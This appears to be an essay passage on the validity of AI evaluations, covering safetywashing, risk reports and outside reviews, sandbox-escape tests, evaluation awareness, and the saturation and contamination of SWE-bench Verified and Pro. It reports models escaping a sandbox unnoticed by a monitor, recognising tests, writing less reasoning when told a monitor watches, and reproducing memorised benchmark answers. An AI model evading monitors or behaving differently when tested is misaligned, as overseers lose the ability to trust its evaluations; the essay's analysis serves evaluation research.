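Some benchmarks are labeled "safety," so readers may take a higher score as a sign of lower risk. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether these scores measure anything separate from general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning, by comparing the two across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

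Suppose scores on a safety benchmark have a correlation of 0.8 with capability. We would then expect a new model that is two standard deviations above average in capability to score 1.6 standard deviations above average on "safety", even if its developer had done nothing to make it safer. If it scores 1.5, its developer can announce a large improvement over older models, even though the model did slightly worse than expected for its capability. Comparing the actual score with the expected one shows whether the safety work added anything.

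A correlated score may still measure something real. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. A more capable successor that misreads fewer instructions will cause fewer accidents, even if no one set out to make it safer. But the same improvement would also make it more effective for someone trying to do harm, so its score and the overall risk could rise together.

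*Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety research by goals that can be empirically separated from general capability progress. This is a sensible standard for judging whether a new safety technique works, but it is less suited to judging whether a particular model is safe to release, because the harm a model could do depends partly on its capability.

Some properties that evaluators care about now get worse as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A developer could not improve its results on a test of these properties just by building a more capable model.

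Developers can also train models in ways that raise an alignment score directly. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it reports (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Parsing researchers had the same problem of training for the test. Checking whether the score correlates with capability would not reveal this problem, because such training can raise the score without making the model more capable.

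### How developers use the results

Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model and its test results, when they release a major model. Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a series of claims about *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means they are not very good at doing things undetected. Other claims are that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Only the first claim is a rule-out argument based on a missing skill.

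Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside evaluators at METR, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they gave limited capability as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They took it on before Anthropic published an announcement about independent evaluators, and had less access to information than the announcement described. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the evaluators did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text.

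An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding when models improve, so evaluators need to know how close a model is to the limit. That has become difficult. In June, METR ran Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish the bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Its reasons included the model's poor choice of success measures on an open-ended task and signs that the model's progress was in line with earlier trends. These reasons are reasonable, but they depend much more on judgement than a failed test does.

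Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company kept its "low" rating for the risk from automated research although its best task-based tests had saturated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk had been low for the models of mid-July, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

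METR has also accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions without accepting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The lack of such reports is informative once many people have used a model for months, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

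Anthropic's evidence on biology now goes beyond written questions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants believed they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other). Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk.

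This exercise provides more direct evidence than a quiz because it measures what people produce with the model. But the time savings are based on people's estimates, which can be badly wrong. The programmers in METR's first productivity trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what results would have crossed the threshold. Without a limit fixed in advance, a developer can keep accepting small increases without ever having to act.

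Readers can also overestimate what an outside test covers. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days to judge how much it might speed up AI research. In a summary included in Anthropic's system card, METR explains that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was uncertain.

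AISI has tested one covert skill more directly, by asking models to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the times it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

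That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better guide to what the model could do if it were willing, and the 16% to what this version did when asked. Neither figure is enough to establish the danger of a real escape, because the researchers had told the model to break out and switched off its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But an evaluator could no longer rule out the danger by arguing that models lack the skill to get past a monitor.

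### When the model recognizes the test

A parser assigned the same tree to a sentence whether or not anyone was scoring it, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This affects tests of what a model can do, since it might deliberately underperform. It affects tests of how a model chooses to behave even more, because a model that would misbehave only when nobody was checking could pass every test it recognized.

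凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure covers one model in one test, and considering the possibility is not the same as being sure of it. To show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, we would also need to know how often it has the same thought during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would not help it tell the two apart. The figure also doesn't show that the model behaved any better because of its suspicion.

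The figure does imply that evaluators can't defend good results on that test by assuming the model took it for real. In another invented example, there is a 0.2 chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and a test catches such a model half the time if the model suspects nothing. A clean result then lowers the chance to 0.11. But if the model recognizes 96% of tests and always behaves well when it does, a model that would misbehave in real use passes 98% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only from 0.2 to 0.197. This is the worst case, since it treats every suspicion as a decision to behave well for the evaluator, but a clean result wouldn't distinguish it from the harmless case.

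Anthropic has tried to measure how often suspicion affects what a model does. In its automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator found a link between the model's awareness of being tested and a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% does not conflict with AISI's 96%, because Anthropic's measure is stricter and comes from different tests.

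cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model might become more careful, or it might take more risks because it believes the consequences aren't real. Without knowing which, a reader of the system card can't tell whether the test results look better or worse than real behaviour would. Anthropic could learn more by giving the model the same tasks with its awareness of testing strengthened or suppressed, and comparing what it does.

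According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Evaluators find such remarks in what models write before they answer, but newer models more often solve hard problems without written reasoning. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't suspect one.

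### The case for testing components anyway

Despite these faults, component tests have practical advantages over a trial of the real task. Participants in the Active Site trial spent a total of roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, supervised by a safety programme and an ethics board. Two of the developers released new models while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. A developer deciding whether to release a model has far less time. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5. Evaluators can easily give a model a set of written questions in that time, and they can reuse the same questions on every new model to watch for changes.

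Component tests are also safer to run than tests of the complete task. The VCT leaves out hazardous material but still tests skills that matter for dangerous work. The sandbox-escape tests used simulated sandboxes. For the worst harms, no acceptable test of the complete task exists, so the realistic choice is often between an indirect test and no test.

Component tests can also warn of a harm before it is possible. If a system needs several skills to do damage, evaluators may see it acquire some of them well before it has them all. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research while the risk was still low, which is when a warning is most useful. In May they had asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators of this kind.

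A warning needs less evidence than a rule-in argument. In the first invented example, where dangerous systems failed 10% of the time, a pass raised the chance of danger from 0.2 to 0.43. That does not establish that the system is dangerous, but it would justify a laboratory trial or tighter safeguards before release. A false alarm wastes time and money, but a developer can correct it with further tests, whereas a mistaken clearance is harder to correct because it gives the developer less reason to keep testing. Evaluators can therefore tolerate a good deal of error when they use a component test to decide what to investigate next, but to release a system because it failed the test, they need strong evidence that a dangerous system would have passed.

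## How to tell that a component test is losing its value

Evaluators often keep using a component test for years while the systems they test change completely. The test can become saturated, meaning the top systems all score near the maximum, or obsolete, meaning its scores no longer provide information about the target. Either can happen without the other, and they call for different remedies.

### Saturated but useful, unsaturated but obsolete

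Supervised parsers, which are trained on treebanks, have saturated the Penn Treebank test, but the score is still useful to a developer whose program reads parse trees. If a newly trained parser scores 80 instead of 96, the developer knows that something has gone wrong, and a drop that large can make the program worse. The film-review program that Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested got worse once its parser's attachment score fell below a threshold between 83 and 85.

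For prompted language models, the same test is unsaturated but close to obsolete. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had scores that were far apart and well below the ceiling, but those scores are a very poor guide to how much the models understand. GPT-4 scored below SPATTER, a 1995 parser that could not answer a single question about the sentences it parsed. The scores are still somewhat informative, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 and was the better model.

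Whether a test is saturated therefore depends on which systems we compare, and whether it is obsolete depends on what we want to infer from its scores. We can detect saturation from a leaderboard, but we have to measure the target to detect obsolescence.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index of saturation that runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. With the scores written as fractions, and n the number of test items, the steps are:

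```
Effective sample size:      n_eff = n^α          (default α = 0.5)
Standard error of the gap:  SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )
Relative gap:               R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
Saturation index:           exp(−R²)
```

If the top five systems have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. At an index of 0.7, the leader is about 0.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth system.

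Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n as the effective sample size (α = 0.5), whereas ordinary statistics would use n itself (α = 1). They wanted to compare tests with a few dozen to several hundred thousand items, and with α = 1 the largest tests would hardly ever count as saturated.

In the comparison by Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, the best Penn Treebank score is 96.40 and the fifth best is 96.33, a gap of 0.0007 as a proportion. Section 23 has 2,416 sentences, so with α = 0.5 the effective sample size is about 49. The standard error is 0.038, R is 0.0007/0.038, or about 0.02, and the index is 0.9997. With α = 1, the standard error falls to 0.0054, R rises to 0.13, and the index is 0.98, so the test is very highly saturated with either value of α.

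Most tests are less clear-cut. The next table adds five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. They published the index for α = 0.5, and the figures for α = 1 follow from the same formula.

| Test | Items | Gap, first to fifth, in points | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, section 23 | 2,416 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
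| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

The mathematics test goes from very high saturation to low when α changes, even though its scores stay the same. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks in the study stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for comparing the saturation of two tests than for deciding whether a particular test is saturated.

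Neither setting is quite right for parsing. With α = 0.5, the 6.7 points between the 2020 leader and Charniak's parser of 2000 would not be a statistically significant difference, which is hard to believe. With α = 1, the formula is based on the number of sentences, but bracket F1 is based on phrases. If we enter the roughly 42,000 phrases in section 23, the index drops to 0.75. That overstates the evidence, because phrases in one sentence are not independent and a single misplaced attachment can produce several bracket errors. A researcher with the parsers' output could compare the parsers sentence by sentence, which is more sensitive than any of these calculations, but leaderboards rarely provide that output.

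The formula also leaves out the best possible score, so the index alone can't distinguish saturation from what Akhtar and colleagues call *stagnation*, in which the leading systems are indistinguishable but still well short of that score. A stagnant test may start to separate systems again when someone invents a better kind of model. Akhtar and colleagues consider LiveBench stagnant because its index is 0.99 but its leaders score only about 79%. On the Penn Treebank, the annotators' inconsistencies suggest that the leaders are close to the best possible score, though nobody knows exactly what it is.

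Of the 60 benchmarks, 15 had high saturation and 14 had very high saturation. The combined share rose from 42.9% among tests less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant, but when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together, age and number of items were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index when more items reduce the standard error.

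Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Public and private tests did not differ measurably, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from hiding the questions. Hiding them may also be worthwhile because it makes a model less likely to have memorized the answers, which helps keep scores meaningful even if the top models' scores still converge.

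### Six signs of obsolescence

The signs in the next table are a synthesis of the parsing evidence, not an established checklist, and nobody has tested how well they work for other skills.

| Sign | Data needed | When parsing showed it | False alarm to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps among the leaders fall below annotation disagreement | Leaders' scores, and test items that several people have marked independently | 2019–2020, when the five best parsers were within 0.07 points | Disagreement that affects all systems equally can leave a small gap meaningful |
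| Rankings among the leaders stop matching a direct test of the target | Results for the same leading systems on both tests, with margins of error | 2008 for protein extraction, 2010 for PETE | There may be too few systems, or questions chosen because the leaders failed them |
| Systems built without the component reach the target | Target scores for systems that lack the component | 2006 for protein extraction, by 2021 for inference | The system may have the skill in another form, or use a shortcut on the target test |
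| Training the component no longer moves the target | Matched systems with and without the training, and a control for extra text or computation | 2017 for film reviews, 2021 and 2026 for language models | The training may have been too short or used poor examples |
| Working systems drop the component | A record of what deployed systems contain and why developers removed parts | By 2023, when GPT-4 worked without a parser | Developers may drop a component because it is still too weak |
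| Evaluators can test the target directly at bearable cost | The cost, reliability and risks of a direct test | 2010 in part, with PETE, and fully once language models could attempt whole tasks | The direct test may be another proxy, with faults of its own |

Annotators' arbitrary choices can separate two parsers by luck, or because one parser has learned the annotators' habits. As an invented example, suppose 3% of the phrases in section 23 are arbitrary choices, and a parser matches each of them half the time. Luck would then typically separate two equally good parsers by about 25 phrases, or 0.06 points, which is close to the whole gap between the five leaders. A parser that had learned the annotators' habits perfectly would match about 630 more phrases, a gain of 1.5 points, without being any better at analyzing English. A lead of half a point would therefore be too large for luck but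 could still come from habits.

When developers remove a component, it matters whether they found it useless or merely unreliable. As Magerman noted, text processing moved away from inaccurate parsers in the 1990s, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that parsing was unnecessary. Parsers then improved, and by 2008 every parser that Miyao and colleagues tried helped a program find interacting proteins.

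Evidence that the parsing score ranked the leading parsers poorly had appeared by 2010, about ten years before their scores converged. Anyone who waited for the scores to converge would have spent another decade choosing parsers by small differences in F1. The PETE comparison was too small to justify abandoning the score, but it was a good reason to run a larger comparison.

When scores converge, a developer can build a harder or cleaner test of the same skill. That won't help if systems can reach the target without that skill. A treebank with no annotation errors would have ranked the parsers of 2020 more accurately, but it would not have made parse trees a better measure of what GPT-4 understands.

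A single system that does the harm without the tested skill is enough to defeat a rule-out argument, even if the test still separates systems well and its scores correlate with danger in most of them.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on bug fixes from open-source Python projects, is a corrected version of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Some of the original's tests rejected correct solutions, and many of its problem descriptions were ambiguous. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. It also used the new benchmark as a proxy for safety risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes skill at software tasks as a key part of the Medium risk level for models that act autonomously.

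In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It asked at least six experienced engineers to review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

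The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the automated tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include, and the remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

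OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. In one case Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized, so its evidence shows that all three models were contaminated but not how much this raised their scores.

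The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't give, a model that remembers the original solution passes while one that works out its own fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter called "edit_only", which the tests required but the description didn't mention, and the software version that introduced it.

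Other groups found a lower rate of faulty problems. Epoch AI had put it at 5% to 10%, and METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty, even if all 362 problems outside the audit are sound.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model had trouble with. If the tests are unfair on 16% of all problems, a model that scores 32% fails 68%, and unfair tests can explain at most about a quarter of its failures. For a model that scores 81% and fails 19%, they could explain more than four-fifths. METR studied models that passed between 32% and 66% of its sample. The same number of faulty problems can matter little when a test is new but ruin its comparisons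 among the best models later.

Scores kept rising after OpenAI's announcement. On the discussion site Hacker News, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, replied that the test was now saturated at 93.9%, a score from an Anthropic model, but that weaker models still had room to improve on it. Another commenter objected that OpenAI's complaint was about faulty tests and memorized answers, not saturation. A third noticed that scores above 93% conflicted with the audit. If models could not solve any of the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scores 93.9% must have passed at least 51 of them, so either it remembered or guessed what the tests required, or many of the problems were more solvable than the reviewers believed.

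Anthropic continued to report the test but tried to allow for memorization. *SWE-bench*, a summary of its system card for Mythos Preview, describes how a Claude-based auditor estimated the probability that each patch came from memory. If a problem was flagged for any model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score. It repeated the comparison with stricter and looser cutoffs, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every one. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the other models, but the filter doesn't check for unfair tests and could miss a solution that a model remembers but writes differently.

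### A short-lived replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement because it has longer and more realistic tasks. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of its problems, done with help from Claude. Many of the automated tests barely checked the requested feature. In one problem about user registration without an email address, both tests supplied an email address. The tests for another problem came from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution would fail.

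OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of it was broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Of 731 public problems, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The engineers more often objected that the tests were too lenient. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation.

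By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models must have passed some of the broken problems to score that high. Lenient tests and copying are two likely reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

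SWE-bench Verified showed some but not all of the six signs. Top scores rose six points in half a year, a small gain compared with the 16% of problems that reviewers considered faulty. The maintainers in METR's study often disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions. They also found one model's code clearly worse than another's, though the two had nearly the same score, which is some evidence that scores no longer matched a direct test of the target. The study also showed that evaluators could afford to run such a test.

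The other signs were missing. Nobody has built a system that does a programmer's job but can't fix bugs, and developers have not removed bug fixing from their coding agents. No published experiment shows that genuine improvement at fixing bugs fails to help with the rest of the job. Bug fixing is still a sensible component to test, unlike drawing Penn trees after language models had replaced the pipeline. OpenAI was therefore right to look for a better test of the same skill, though its first choice was poor.

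### What to do with an ageing test

The least drastic option is to keep the test as a regression check, which shows whether a change has broken something that used to work. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the absolute score then matters less than how it changes. If a small language model drops 20 points on a knowledge test after its developer updates the training data, the developer should investigate, even if the test is useless for comparing the best models. A saturated test works well for this because a working system should pass nearly everything. A contaminated test is less suitable, since a model may still remember the answers after losing the skill.

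Evaluators can also keep publishing the score but limit what they claim it shows. One Hacker News commenter trusted SWE-bench Verified to show that a model scoring 90% was better than one scoring 40%, but not that 93% was better than 90%. A developer could state next to the score the range over which differences are informative. For the film-review program, the developer would say that a higher attachment score is useful only up to that point between 83 and 85. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards show confidence intervals and the spread among the leaders, so that readers don't mistake noise for progress.

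A developer can make a restricted claim only if it can measure the fault well enough. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same summary of its system card, Anthropic faced this choice with two tests that include images. For CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, it wrote 100 altered questions. Models scored slightly higher on these than on the originals, which suggests that memorization had not helped them much, and Anthropic reported the results. It left out MMMU-Pro because it could not easily write equivalent questions and had no way to estimate memorization's effect.

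A third option is to re-test the proxy against its target on a schedule, for example with each new generation of models. METR's comparison with maintainers is due for a repeat with today's models. The main difficulty is finding enough systems. An evaluator needs about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and there are rarely 29 leading models at one time. The evaluator can learn more from a few models by checking individual tasks, as METR did when it asked which passing patches a maintainer would accept.

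It helps to decide in advance what result would lead to retiring the test. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to write rules for revising, expanding or retiring a test when they design it. A developer has an obvious reason to think a test is still good when its model ranks first, and to doubt it when its model falls behind. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified while competing on it. It published examples that let others check its reasons, but a rule written when the test was released in 2024 would have made the decision easier to trust.

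Retirement also creates a need for a replacement, which is likely to be harder to build. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the usefulness of a single test item for comparing the best systems:

usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, from 0 to 1, is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when its input is zero, so an item is most useful when its difficulty matches the models' ability. Most models will fail a much harder item and pass a much easier one, so neither can separate them. As c rises, a fixed set of questions loses value, and new questions must be harder.

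Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing questions rises faster and faster with difficulty, because fewer people can write the harder ones. They also argue that private companies will spend too little on good tests, because much of the benefit goes to others. These conclusions depend on their assumptions, and AI may weaken the one about cost. OpenAI notes that models can now find benchmark faults that would once have been too expensive for people to look for.

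Press advises making new benchmarks much too hard for current models. El Filali and Bedar report his view that a new benchmark on which the best model already scores 80% is dead, and recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Such a test lasts longer, but at first it provides little information because nearly every model fails nearly every item. SWE-bench Pro started at 23.3% and lost most of its room for improvement within a year. An evaluator who needs to compare models both now and in three years could include items of widely varying difficulty and report each difficulty level separately.

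The greatest loss in retiring a test is often its long series of comparable scores. Even improving a test can break the series. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits in its version of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models scored significantly higher. It re-ran the key models, but its default graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. Parsing researchers had to choose between old and corrected trees when Bies and colleagues published their corrections in 2015. Those who stayed with the old trees kept the long series of scores but also the annotation errors.

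Evaluators can avoid part of this loss by running both tests on the same systems before they stop using the old one. With results from a dozen systems, they can work out roughly which score on the new test corresponds to a given score on the old one. This works only if the two tests measure much the same skill, and only over the range of scores that those systems cover.

The overlap also has to include older systems. In 2012, Kummerfeld and colleagues could run parsers from the previous fifteen years because researchers had kept the programs. But if a company withdraws a language model without having released its weights, nobody outside the company can give that model a new test. An evaluator who expects to replace a test should therefore run the replacement on current models while they are still available, even if the old test seems to be working well.
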